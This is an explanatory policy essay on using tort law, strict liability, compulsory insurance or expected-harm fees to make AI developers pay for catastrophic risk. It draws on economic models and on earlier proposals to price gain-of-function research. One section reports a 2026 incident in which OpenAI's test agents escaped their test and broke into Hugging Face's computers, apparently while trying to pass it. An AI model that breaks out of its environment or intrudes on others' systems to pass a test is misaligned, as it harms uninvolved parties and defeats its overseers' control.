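# Can tort liability make AI developers pay for catastrophic risk?

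## Background: why a developer may take more risk than society would accept

Tort law is the part of civil law under which injured people can make whoever caused the injury pay. Courts routinely apply it to car accidents, faulty products and medical mistakes. Some legal scholars and politicians now want to apply it to the development of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models as well. They reason that a company which expects to pay for the damage its models do will build them more carefully, or hold them back until it can do so. But no company could pay for the damage people fear most from AI.

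Suppose a company can earn several billion dollars by releasing a new model, but the release has a small chance of killing a very large number of people, most of whom have never bought anything from the company. The law could forbid the release, or it could allow it and charge the company for the risk. If charged, the company would release the model only if it was worth more to the company than the danger it created.

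AI companies describe their own position in similar terms. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation near $2 trillion. In a draft prospectus reviewed by Reuters, the company warns investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to the Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* (October 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

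The Common Dreams article also supports liability, but it mainly calls for control in advance. It argues that insurance, bonds and compensation funds work only if money can repair the harm afterwards, which it can't after a catastrophe, so a public authority should license and test models before release and have the power to stop them. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues instead that no regulator yet knows which rules would make such models safe, that developers know more than anyone else, and that making them pay for whatever harm they cause is the way to put their knowledge to use.

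### Risks that fall on strangers

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to the decision that causes it, such as the exhaust fumes that a driver's neighbours breathe. With AI, the decision is a deal between a developer and its customers. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview, Weil points out that the product's price does not reflect risks to third parties, because they are not part of that deal. This can happen even when neither the developer nor its customers are reckless.

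The amount missing from the price is the expected harm, which is the probability of each possible harm multiplied by its size, summed over all of them. In the interview, Weil gives the example of a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of wiping out humanity. The first risk contributes 100 expected deaths and the second, with about eight billion people alive, contributes 8,000. The interviewer estimates that US regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, which brings the total to about $81 billion. Nearly all of that comes from the risk of extinction, even though it is a hundred times less likely, and the total doesn't count the generations who would never be born.

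Nobody can reliably measure probabilities like these, and if the chance of extinction were ten times higher, the total would be almost ten times higher too. A charge on a particular release has to be based on the risk which that release adds, which is much smaller than Amodei's one in four, a guess about the whole future of AI. Weil argues that a court should ask what the people who trained and deployed the system ought to have believed about its risk when they made those decisions.

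A developer internalises a risk when it would bear the harm itself and so takes that harm into account in its decisions. Weil wants developers to be as cautious as they would be if they owned the world and stood to lose all of it. They already bear part of the risk, because their executives would die in a catastrophe that killed everyone, and Weil grants that this is a deterrent. But executives give their own deaths less weight than they would give eight billion deaths if they had to answer for them all, and developers leave that difference out of their decisions.

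Commercial pressure makes the problem worse. Weil mentions races in which the winner takes most of the market. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80 percent of it non-cancellable. Common Dreams argues that such commitments become a strong incentive against any pause once the company also has public shareholders to answer to. Those shareholders can lose no more than they invested. A firm could therefore follow its own interest competently and still release a model that the people exposed to it would, on balance, have refused, though none of this proves that Anthropic or any other company takes too much risk.

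### What a lawsuit does

A tort is a civil wrong other than a breach of contract. The injured person (the plaintiff) sues the person or company that caused the injury (the defendant). They need not have dealt with each other before, so tort law is well suited to harms to strangers. If one firm trained a model, another adapted it and a third sold it, the plaintiff may be able to sue all three, but cannot collect more than the full loss in total.

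In an ordinary accident case, the plaintiff has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant failed to meet it, that this failure caused the injury, and that there was a real loss. In the United States, judges decide questions of law, such as what duty the defendant owed, and juries usually decide the facts. A plaintiff who wins receives compensatory damages, which are meant to make the plaintiff whole, in theory leaving him as well off as if he had never been injured.

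The theory fails most obviously when the victim dies. Weil told AXRP that tort awards for a death tend to be somewhat lower than the figures regulators use, largely because the awards leave out what the life was worth to the person who lost it. So even a defendant who pays every judgment in full may be paying too little for the risk of killing people.

The prospect of paying damages gives people a reason to be careful before any harm occurs. A driver who knows she will have to pay if she hits someone has a reason to put her phone away, and perhaps to skip an unnecessary trip. Weil wants developers to have the same incentive when they decide whether and how to release a model. Companies respond to the payment they expect, so juries need not get each case right, as long as their awards roughly follow the risk and don't consistently err in one direction.

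Lawsuits work better for some externalities than others. They work well when a car hits a pedestrian, because one victim suffers a large loss with a clear cause. A tax on petrol or pollution works better for the dirty air from a million cars, because each driver does too little harm to each victim for anyone to sensibly sue. AI could cause both kinds of harm. Weil accepts, for example, that nobody could bring a tort suit over misinformation or election interference.

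### Negligence and strict liability

How much of the risk a defendant carries depends on whether the court applies negligence or strict liability. Under negligence, the defendant pays only if the harm came from a failure to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it causes no matter how much care it took.

Under negligence, a driver who is sober, watching the road and within the speed limit owes nothing if a child runs out from between parked cars and he cannot stop in time. Weil stresses that the court's inquiry in such a case is narrow. It will ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. In law and economics terms, the court examines his care level (how safely he drove) and ignores his activity level (whether he drove at all, and how much).

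If a contractor blasts rock with dynamite and a flying stone injures a passer-by, she has to pay even if she used the right charge and cleared the area. Courts reserve this strict liability for activities they regard as abnormally dangerous, which means uncommon activities that can create large risks even when done carefully, such as blasting or keeping a pet tiger. The passer-by still has to prove that the blast caused the injury, and the contractor is liable only for foreseeable harms that result from what makes blasting dangerous.

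Under negligence, a careful driver is not liable for the accidents he still causes, so the people around him bear that risk. A contractor who uses dynamite is strictly liable, which means she pays for the harm she causes even when she is careful. She therefore has a reason to ask whether a mechanical digger would do, or whether the job is worth blasting for. This incentive is the main attraction of strict liability for AI. Safety is an unsolved technical problem, and a developer could adopt every precaution the industry treats as standard and still have a dangerous model. Under negligence, that developer can release it and leave strangers to bear the remaining risk. Weil would have courts treat training and deploying advanced models that nobody fully understands as they treat blasting with dynamite.

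One worry is that liability would stop useful work. Weil replies that expected liability deters developers only when it rivals the benefits of the model, which is when society should want caution. This is partly right, but it assumes that developers receive those benefits through the prices customers pay. Benefits can be externalities too. If a model helps to cure a disease, patients may gain far more than the developer earns, and a developer who pays for all the harm but receives only some of the benefit may drop a project that was worth doing. Safety research has a similar problem, since rivals can use the results for free. Weil expects developers to underinvest in it even if they pay for their harms, and suggests prizes and subsidies.

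### The Hugging Face incident

An accident in July 2026 made these questions practical. OpenAI was testing AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) when they escaped the test and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July. The agents seem to have been trying to pass the test, according to Pringle's *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (2026). In September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told a House committee that developers' liability for what they build is the best way to guarantee safety (FedScoop, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). In October a member of Congress proposed a bill that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

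Tort law depends on the injured party coming forward. The test harmed Hugging Face, which had no part in it, so the company was the natural plaintiff, but it chose not to sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked OpenAI to provide $100 million worth of computing power for work on cyber defence, as Jacobs recounts in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*. Delangue told CNN that a company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the wish for long court battles with the largest AI developers, according to a Russian-language report, *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026).

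Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public interest law group, sued OpenAI on 29 September, accusing it of "externalizing the harms" of unsafe decisions (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group wants an injunction, a court order to stop the conduct. OpenAI says the case has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). California's attorney general also sued OpenAI in November. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI company has found (AFP, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*).

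California is also seeking an injunction, an order to end the alleged public nuisance, and civil penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation it proves, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has yet tested the allegations. The state counts at least 80 incidents. If each were a single violation, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, though a court might count violations differently. Compensation for Hugging Face might not have been large either, since the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets. Compensatory damages cover only the harm that happened, but people worry about the incident mostly because the same failure could have been much worse.

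### Three kinds of project

Whether to forbid a risky project or charge the developer for it depends a good deal on what extra precautions could achieve. Some projects are worth doing with the precautions already in place, because their benefits exceed their expected harm, though more precautions might still be worth their cost. Other projects would currently do more harm than good in expectation, but the developer could make them safe enough to leave a net gain even after paying for the precautions. And some projects are not worth doing at any available level of safety, because the best precautions would still leave too much danger or would cost more than the project could ever return.

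A developer might have a model that could help a user build a biological weapon. If filters and checks on customers would stop nearly all such use at a tolerable cost, the developer should put them in place and then release the model. But Weil thinks even state-of-the-art safeguards might not give adequate protection against such a model. If they don't, no version the developer could release today is worth the risk.

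A project that is "too dangerous to permit at current safety levels" may be worth doing if made safer, or it may not be worth doing at any available level of safety. In the first case, a ban forfeits the value of the safer version unless the law lifts the ban once the developer has made the necessary improvements. Society loses nothing from a ban in the second case.

The precautions available to a developer also change over time. Weil told AXRP that a developer who sees a one in a million chance that releasing a model now would cause extinction should wait, perhaps six months, until researchers have better tools for understanding what goes on inside it. Waiting is itself a precaution, and it means giving up six months of the model's benefits.

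Outsiders often cannot tell whether more safety would make a project worthwhile or whether the developer should abandon it. The developer is better placed to know, but if it pays nothing for the risk, it has little reason to find out, because any release that covers its own costs looks worthwhile to it. A charge equal to the expected harm would give it a reason. The developer would spend more on safety if that made the project worthwhile and abandon the project if nothing did, and the government would not have to work out in advance which precautions were right.

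## How a price on expected harm decides whether a project goes ahead

A simple model shows when such a charge leads to the right decision. Let V be a project's benefit to everyone, minus the ordinary costs of building and running it, and let B be the part of V that the developer keeps. The developer can spend x on safety. The probability that the project causes one large harm is p(x), which falls as x rises. If H is the monetary value of that harm, the expected harm is p(x)H.

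Adding up everyone's gains and losses, the project is worth

V − x − p(x)H

Society is best off if the developer chooses the x that makes this figure as large as possible, and drops the project if even the largest figure is negative. But a developer that pays nothing for the risk earns B − x, so it does best by spending nothing on safety and going ahead whenever B is above zero. The model leaves out other reasons developers have to be careful, such as their reputation and their own survival.

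If the developer has to pay a charge equal to the expected harm, it earns

B − x − p(x)H

Neither V nor B depends on x, so society and the developer now want the same safety spending, the x that minimizes x + p(x)H. When x can vary smoothly, this is the point where one more dollar of safety spending cuts the expected harm by one dollar, or −p′(x)H = 1. If it goes ahead, a company that keeps a tenth of the benefit will spend as much on safety as one that keeps all of it.

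Whether the project goes ahead depends on B. The cost of the risk, C, is the smallest value of x + p(x)H. Society wants the project if V is greater than C, but the developer proceeds only if B is greater than C. If C is greater than B but less than V, the charge stops a project that society would want.

The developer could pay this charge as a fee before release, or it could pay nothing at first and the whole of H if the harm happens, which costs it p(x)H on average. The two are equivalent for the developer only if it can pay H and cares about the average outcome, not how widely outcomes vary.

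### An invented project

Suppose a new AI model would bring $200 billion in benefits, of which its developer would keep $60 billion, but might cause $10 trillion in harm. The chance of that harm is 5% if the developer spends nothing on safety, 1% if it spends $10 billion and 0.1% if it spends $40 billion. These figures are invented.

| Safety spending | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Value to society | Developer's payoff, no charge | Developer's payoff, full charge |
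|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 5% | $500bn | −$300bn | +$60bn | −$440bn |
| $10bn | 1% | $100bn | +$90bn | +$50bn | −$50bn |
| $40bn | 0.1% | $10bn | +$150bn | +$20bn | +$10bn |

Without a charge, the developer releases the 5% version and makes $60 billion, while society as a whole loses $300 billion on average. With the charge, the developer would lose money on the 5% and 1% versions and make $10 billion on the 0.1% version, which is also the best version for society. The first $10 billion of safety spending removes $400 billion of expected harm and the next $30 billion removes another $90 billion, so both are worth the money.

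Suppose that nobody has invented the $40 billion method yet. The developer can't make a profit on any version it could release, so the charge works like a ban. Once someone invents the method, the developer can go ahead, and no regulator has to notice the invention or rewrite a rule. The developer also has a reason to look for the method, but a weak one, because the invention is worth $10 billion to the developer and $150 billion to society.

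Until the safer method is available, the charge also blocks the 1% version, which would be worth $90 billion to society. This is the main objection to the charge, but it is easier to judge after seeing how the same project fares under negligence.

### What negligence leaves out

Courts don't normally calculate the expected harm, p(x)H, in advance, but strict liability imposes a cost close to it. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the economist Steven Shavell worked out how strict liability and negligence differ in their effects on how much care people take and how much they engage in a risky activity.

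Take a driver who chooses how carefully to drive, x, and how many miles, y. The driving is worth a(x, y) to her, and less the more care she takes. Each mile causes pedestrians an expected loss of l(x), which falls with care. The total gain to everyone is

W = a(x, y) − y·l(x)

Under strict liability, the driver pays for all the accidents she causes. Her own gain is then also a(x, y) − y·l(x), so the care and mileage that are best for her are also best overall. Under negligence, she takes the care that the court requires and then keeps driving until another mile is worth nothing to her, although each mile still adds l(x) to pedestrians' expected losses. Similarly, businesses such as taxi firms don't pay for accidents if they take due care, so their fares are too low and their passengers take too many rides.

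Shavell allows y to be zero, so his result also covers the decision whether to release an AI model at all.

Suppose a court regards the $10 billion method as reasonable care because most of the industry uses it. A developer that adopts it earns $50 billion and owes nothing if disaster follows, so it has no reason to spend another $30 billion on the 0.1% version. If the court instead required the $40 billion method, the developer would adopt it and still earn $20 billion. A well-informed court can therefore get the level of care right under negligence.

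That court would find it much harder to stop a project that isn't worth doing. If the model's benefits were only $80 billion and the $10 billion method were the safest available, release would cost society $30 billion on average, but a careful developer would still earn $50 billion. Shavell shows that courts could partly make up for this by requiring more care than would otherwise be worth its cost, which makes the activity less attractive.

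Courts could instead ask whether the activity itself was reasonable, but Shavell doubts they are competent to do so, because they would have to decide how many miles a person should drive or how much an industry should produce. To decide whether a developer should have released a model at all, a court would need to estimate the model's benefits across the whole economy. Under strict liability, it only has to establish who caused the harm and how large it was.

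Negligence also gives firms little reason to take other precautions that the court's standard omits. Shavell gives the example of research into safer technology. His later article, *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018), adds precautions that a court cannot observe. A hunter who saw hikers earlier in the day knows that a distant shot is riskier than it looks, but a court may never learn what he saw. Strict liability gives him a reason to hold his fire anyway. A developer's private doubts about a safety test are probably just as hard to prove.

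The later article also explains why strict liability makes sense for activities that remain dangerous even when people take reasonable care. When the remaining risk is large, strict liability could prevent a lot of harm. Walking harms almost nobody, so strict liability for walkers could achieve almost nothing.

Shavell's 1980 result rests on the generous assumptions that the legal system costs nothing to run and that injurers pay in full. He also begins with accidents that victims can do nothing to prevent. If pedestrians could reduce accidents by walking less, no liability rule would lead both drivers and pedestrians to limit their activity by the right amount, because that would require each to bear the whole loss. This matters little for an AI catastrophe, since the people at risk could do almost nothing to avoid it.

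### When the developer keeps too little of the benefit

If the $10 billion method is the safest available, negligence leads to a better outcome than strict liability for the hypothetical project. Under negligence, the developer releases the 1% version, and society gains $90 billion on average. Under strict liability, the developer expects to lose $50 billion and drops the project. The law professor Keith Hylton argues in *A Positive Theory of Strict Liability* (2008) that the choice between the two rules depends partly on how much an activity's benefits, as well as its risks, fall on other people.

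Weil (2024) argues again in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that strict liability, properly applied, stops only projects whose risks exceed their benefits. But strict liability would stop the 1% version, even though its $200 billion of benefits exceed its $100 billion of expected harm.

How often this would happen depends on the gap between B and V. Weil (2024) writes in *The limits of liability* that developers and their customers largely capture the benefits of more capable AI. But whatever customers gain beyond the price they pay counts toward V, not B. This causes no trouble in Shavell's taxi market, because each ride adds its own small risk, the fare covers that risk, and passengers who value the ride at more than the fare still take it. Much of the danger from an AI model, however, may come from releasing it at all, regardless of how many people use it. The developer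 then has to recover the whole charge from its total revenue. Unless it can get each customer to pay close to what the model is worth to them, it may have to give up a project that its customers as a group would have been willing to pay for.

Weil proposes subsidising the benefits through grants, tax credits and prizes, while still charging for the harm. In the hypothetical project, the government could pay the developer $140 billion, the value of the benefits that go to other people. The developer's payoff from each version would then equal that version's value to society. The developer would release the 1% version if nothing safer existed, switch to the 0.1% version when it could, and still not release the 5% version.

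Lowering the charge would work less well than a subsidy for the benefits, because a discount is worth most to the developer on the most dangerous version, while a subsidy is worth the same on all three. If the developer had to pay only 30% of the expected harm, it would earn $20 billion from the 1% version and $17 billion from the 0.1% version. It would therefore release the 1% version even with the safer method available, and society would be $60 billion worse off than it could be.

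To set a subsidy, someone has to estimate V. This is difficult because people who gain from a project have no reason to come forward and pay, whereas victims have a reason to prove their losses. *Negative liability* (2009), an article in the *Journal of Legal Studies*, treats harms and benefits to outsiders as symmetrical problems, and notes that the law has general rules making people pay for harm but none rewarding them for benefits. Weil concedes that exempting developers from liability for some risks could make sense if full liability would eliminate benefits to outsiders that exceeded the harm it prevented, and if there were no more precise way to reward those benefits. He thinks this implicit subsidy is probably unnecessary because Congress already spends billions on explicit ones. That may be too little, though, since the developer in the example would need more than $50 billion before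 it released the 1% version.

The objection is also weaker if a safer method will arrive soon, and strongest if none is coming. If the $40 billion method is a year away, blocking the 1% version means society loses a year of benefits but then gets a project worth $150 billion instead of $90 billion. Waiting is better as long as the delay costs less than $60 billion.

Charging for the full harm can also be too lenient. In the model, the developer's earnings are a share of what society gains, but in a race some of those earnings are revenue taken from rivals, which is no gain to society. If this makes the developer's earnings (B) greater than society's gain (V), the developer may pay the whole charge and still go ahead with a project that does more harm than good.

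### Putting a value on mass death

These answers depend heavily on H. An H of $10 trillion corresponds to a million deaths at $10 million a life. If H were $30 trillion, the charge on the 0.1% version would rise to $30 billion and the developer would lose $10 billion by releasing it, although society would still gain $130 billion.

Economists call the $10 million the value of a statistical life, and they infer it from what people give up to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average.

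A charge for expected harm can guide a decision even if no payment could compensate the victims. It only has to reflect how people weigh small risks against the other things they want, and it is not a price at which anyone would agree to die. Shavell's 2018 article includes a short proof that there may be no sum large enough to compensate a badly injured person. If money can raise someone's well-being only so far, and the injury lowers it by more than that, no payment can make up for it. He presumes the same is true of death.

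A finite price on extinction at least lets people compare one small risk with another. Treating extinction as infinitely bad would make the model rule out every project with any chance of causing it, including a project that made extinction from some other cause much less likely.

If each of eight billion lives is valued at $10 million, extinction would cost $80,000 trillion. Society would want the version with $40 billion of safety spending released only if the chance of extinction were below 1 in 500,000, and the developer would release it only if the chance were below 1 in 4 million. In practice, a developer facing this charge could release the model only after convincing whoever set the charge that the danger was close to zero.

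The $80,000 trillion estimate could be too high or too low. The $10 million is an American figure, and people with lower incomes would generally give up less money to avoid the same risk. But people demand much more money for each extra bit of risk as the risk grows, so a value inferred from risks of 1 in 10,000 probably understates how bad a 5% risk would be. Multiplying by eight billion also treats extinction as eight billion separate deaths and ignores everyone who would have lived later.

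### How much extinction risk could growth justify?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, journal article 2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how large a chance of extinction a society should accept in return for the benefits AI might bring.

In Jones's first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% chance of extinction. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about six times what a person consumes in a year. That ratio rises as people get richer, because additional consumption matters less to them while staying alive matters more. He shows that society should keep using the AI until the ratio reaches 10, which is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

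How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, which economists call logarithmic utility, society should use the AI for 40 years. People would then consume 55 times as much as now, after running a one in three risk of extinction. With a commonly used utility function that puts an upper limit on satisfaction, Jones finds that society should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio has to reach only 5. Americans are already past that, so society should not use the AI at all. Jones describes both yearly risk figures as completely made up.

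In his second model, society makes a single choice between carrying on with 2% growth and adopting AI, which brings immediate extinction with some probability and a much richer future otherwise. The table shows the highest extinction probability worth accepting. The left-hand column shows how fast extra consumption loses its value, and a number just above 1 is close to logarithmic utility.

| How fast consumption loses value | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
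|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the bottom two rows, even unlimited consumption justifies only a small gamble, because people who already live well have little to gain from consuming more. They would accept a much higher chance of death now in exchange for halving the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years in the model. Jones finds the near-logarithmic results for unlimited consumption unappealing, and much of economics assumes values above 1. If those values are right, the case for accepting a large risk of extinction depends almost entirely on the hope that AI will greatly extend life.

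Caring more about the future can make Jones's society accept less risk or more, depending on how AI affects the death rate. Jones offers the society unlimited consumption and lowers the rate at which it discounts the future. In the case with a value of 3, this lowers the acceptable risk from 2.6% to 0.9% if AI doesn't reduce the death rate. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 26.9% to 91.0%, because so many future people would enjoy the longer lives.

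These percentages don't show how much risk a developer may take. Jones compares benefits with risks for society as a whole, and in the model the people who bear the risk also get the benefits. He also leaves out safety spending. He says it may be best to delay AI while the risk can still be reduced, and to apply calculations like his only when no further reduction is possible. In the invented project, if $10 billion can reduce a 5% risk to 1%, taking the 5% risk is a mistake even for a society that would accept 26%. Jones also notes that his models treat a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population, whereas many people think extinction is worse.

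### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, focuses on safety spending and takes the arrival of advanced AI as given. He starts from the value of a statistical life. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US output per person (about $85,000). He also points out that the United States gave up nearly 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he doesn't claim this was the right amount.

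In his main case, there is a 1% chance that AI causes extinction in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's output would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This calculation gives future generations no weight. Counting one future generation, the same size as the present population, raises the best level of spending to 29.5% of output.

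Nobody knows how much spending would reduce the risk, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output. It was zero in about a third of the simulations, either because the risk was tiny or because spending barely reduced it, and at least 1% in about two thirds. These shares depend on the ranges Jones chose for the assumptions, and those ranges are guesses. The more useful finding is that large spending can be worthwhile even when the risk is 1%, as long as it meaningfully reduces that risk. One percent of US output is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school.

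Developers are unlikely to spend that much voluntarily. Jones told Gilson that AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company reasons that it would change little by slowing down alone and might be safer than its rivals anyway. Jones suggests taxing GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, and spending the revenue on safety research.

Unlike a charge on expected harm, such a tax would cost a careful developer as much as a careless one using the same number of chips. If the developer of the invented project had to pay a flat $30 billion, it would make $30 billion on the 5% version and $20 billion on the 1% version but lose $10 billion on the 0.1% version, so it would release the 5% version. A flat tax above $60 billion would stop all three. The developer would choose the 0.1% version only if research funded by the tax made that version much cheaper.

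## The original proposal: charging gain-of-function research for its expected harm

The proposal to charge a dangerous project for its expected harm grew out of a dispute about bird flu. In the early 2000s, the H5N1 virus killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it but rarely spread between people. Two teams of virologists wanted to know which genetic changes would let it spread, so that health agencies could watch for them in wild viruses, according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*. In September 2011, Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands told a conference in Malta that his team had made H5N1 contagious in a laboratory mammal. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, reached the same conclusion with a different experiment, as *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* recounts.

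Both teams used ferrets, which catch and spread flu much as people do. Scientists call such work gain-of-function research, meaning experiments they expect to make a potential pandemic pathogen more transmissible or more virulent. A US advisory board at first wanted the two papers published without their methods, which a terrorist might have used to make the virus. It later approved publishing revised versions in full, and both appeared in 2012. Other critics worried more that such a virus would escape by accident. Flu researchers voluntarily paused this work from January 2012 to February 2013 (Selgelid 2016, *Gain-of-Function Research*).

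In 2014, after government laboratories mishandled anthrax, smallpox and H5N1, the Obama administration paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. The pause may have covered about 18 projects at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014, *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*). The government then commissioned a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to weigh the research's risks against its benefits.

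Gryphon estimated the risks of this type of research but described the benefits only in words. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, it put the chance of such research in the United States accidentally causing a global pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1% a year, and it judged the danger of deliberate misuse to be about as serious. The risk of an accident is easier to estimate because an accident has to pass through a known series of steps, and analysts can put a rough probability on each one, whereas nobody can list in advance what a piece of basic research might lead to. When scientists reconstructed the 1918 flu virus in 2005, critics complained that the promised benefits were vague. The scientists later argued that the work had helped in managing the 2009 flu pandemic.

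### Adding the risk to the cost of the grant

In response to this incomplete comparison, Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie (2016), in *Beyond risk-benefit analysis*, proposed that the cost of any research project that could cause a catastrophe should include "an independent estimate of the expected damage". All three worked in Oxford, at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Project. They developed the proposal the next year in a journal article, *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017).

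Suppose two proposals would each cost $1 million, and an outside expert finds that one also carries $3 million of expected harm. That proposal's budget becomes $4 million. The scientists who review grant applications then ask whether its results would be worth $4 million, given what else that money could pay for. They already compare projects with uncertain benefits this way, and they don't have to become experts on laboratory accidents.

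Reviewers still have to compare risks and benefits under this approach, though they never have to write down a figure for the benefits. That is reasonable when the expected harm is a few million dollars, because reviewers decide every year whether projects are worth that much. They have no such experience with projects that would have to be worth billions.

Pricing only the harm is less of a problem here than it was for the AI developer, because a public funder doesn't seek a profit and can count what patients and other scientists would gain.

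The charge would make research budgets look larger. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend that governments raise life sciences funding to match, because they want to move money toward safer research without shrinking science. In their view, the public already pays for the risk through the budgets of agencies that deal with epidemics, but those agencies don't choose which experiments go ahead. Even with extra funding, money spent on the charge could have gone to other research, so the funder and the laboratory would have a reason to look for a safer way to get the same result.

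The proposal leaves open who should estimate the risk and where the money should go. It offers two options, one using insurers and one using a public body.

### Strict liability with compulsory insurance

Under the first route, the legislature would declare gain-of-function research an inherently dangerous activity. Laboratories would then be strictly liable for the accidents they cause, like contractors who blast with dynamite. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think that many courts might reach this result without new legislation, but they want the law to be clear beforehand. Each laboratory would have to buy liability insurance and include the premium in its grant application. After an accident, the insurer would compensate the victims.

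The 2007 escape of foot-and-mouth virus from a laboratory site at Pirbright, England, shows why liability for negligence might not be enough. The virus got out through badly maintained drains, but Farquhar and colleagues write that prosecutors could not seek damages because they could not show that any specific party had been negligent. The government paid to slaughter animals, farmers lost business and consumers paid more for food. The damage could have been far greater. An outbreak in 2001 cost £8 billion, according to *Requiring liability insurance for dual-use research with potentially catastrophic consequences*, an early set of notes on the insurance proposal.

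Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove negligence, but a university might still be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages a court could award. Many universities self-insure, which is enough to cover a sick laboratory worker but not an epidemic. Their financial planners may never have considered the larger risk. Compulsory insurance would force someone to consider it before the work begins.

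This route is attractive mainly because insurers lose money if they misjudge the risk. They will eventually pay out more than they collect if they charge too little, and will lose customers to rivals if they charge too much. They also know about the winner's curse, in which the lowest of several bidders for the same business is often the one that has underestimated the risk. If insurers give discounts for safer equipment, laboratories have a reason to buy it and engineers to invent it.

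However, a pandemic could bankrupt any insurer. The policy researcher Roger Pielke discusses the proposal in *How to Regulate Gain-of-Function Research*. He reports asking some leaders in reinsurance, which insures insurers, whether they could cover the research. They said they could, up to the point where a loss would threaten their own survival. The whole reinsurance industry had $638 billion of capital in 2022, and one estimate puts the economic cost of Covid-19 at $16 trillion.

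Farquhar and colleagues would therefore limit liability to a fixed sum for the whole industry, as the United States does for nuclear power. They argue that a high enough cap would still make laboratories more careful, even though nobody would be charged for the worst outcomes. The invented AI project partly supports them. If its developer were liable for at most $638 billion of the $10 trillion in harm, a fairly priced premium would be about $32 billion for the 5% version, $6 billion for the 1% version and $0.6 billion for the 0.1% version. The developer would profit most from releasing the 1% version, making about $44 billion. That is much better for society than the 5% version, which it would release if it were charged nothing. But the 0.1% version would be $60 billion better still, and the cap gives the developer too little reason to pay for that extra safety.

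Insurers might also stay away because the market is too small. Building a model of laboratory escapes is expensive, and there may be only a few dozen customers, so an insurer might turn down a fairly safe experiment simply because working out the premium would cost more than the premium would bring in. This weakens Pielke's argument that if nobody will insure an experiment, policymakers should take this as a strong sign that it is too dangerous to do. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that governments could subsidise the modelling, and point out that insurers already cover terrorism, which is also hard to predict.

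Insurance can also make people careless, since somebody else pays for their mistakes. The usual remedy is a deductible, the first part of each loss, which the laboratory pays itself.

Deliberate misuse is harder to handle this way. If terrorists made a virus using details from a published paper, the victims would have to prove where the terrorists had learned the method, and a court might never find out. Under the early notes on the proposal, laboratories would be liable only for direct consequences, such as the release of a virus they had made. This would be workable, but if Gryphon was right that misuse is about as dangerous as accidents, laboratories would not be charged for roughly half of the risk.

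### A fee set by a public body

The second route deals with misuse by charging the laboratory in advance, so that nobody has to trace a disaster back to its source. A state-commissioned body would estimate the expected deaths and damage from a type of experiment and convert them into money, using the value of a statistical life. Before running the experiment, a laboratory would pay that sum to a central authority, most naturally the agencies that would have to respond to an epidemic. Governments could start without persuading any insurer to take part.

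The weakness of this route is that the assessors lose nothing if they are wrong. These estimates involve a lot of judgment, so scientists who want the work to continue and politicians who want it stopped would both have reason to pressure the assessors. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues expect insurers to resist such pressure better because their own money is at stake. The paper also leaves some practical questions open, such as whether the government of the laboratory's country should keep the whole fee when a pandemic would harm people everywhere.

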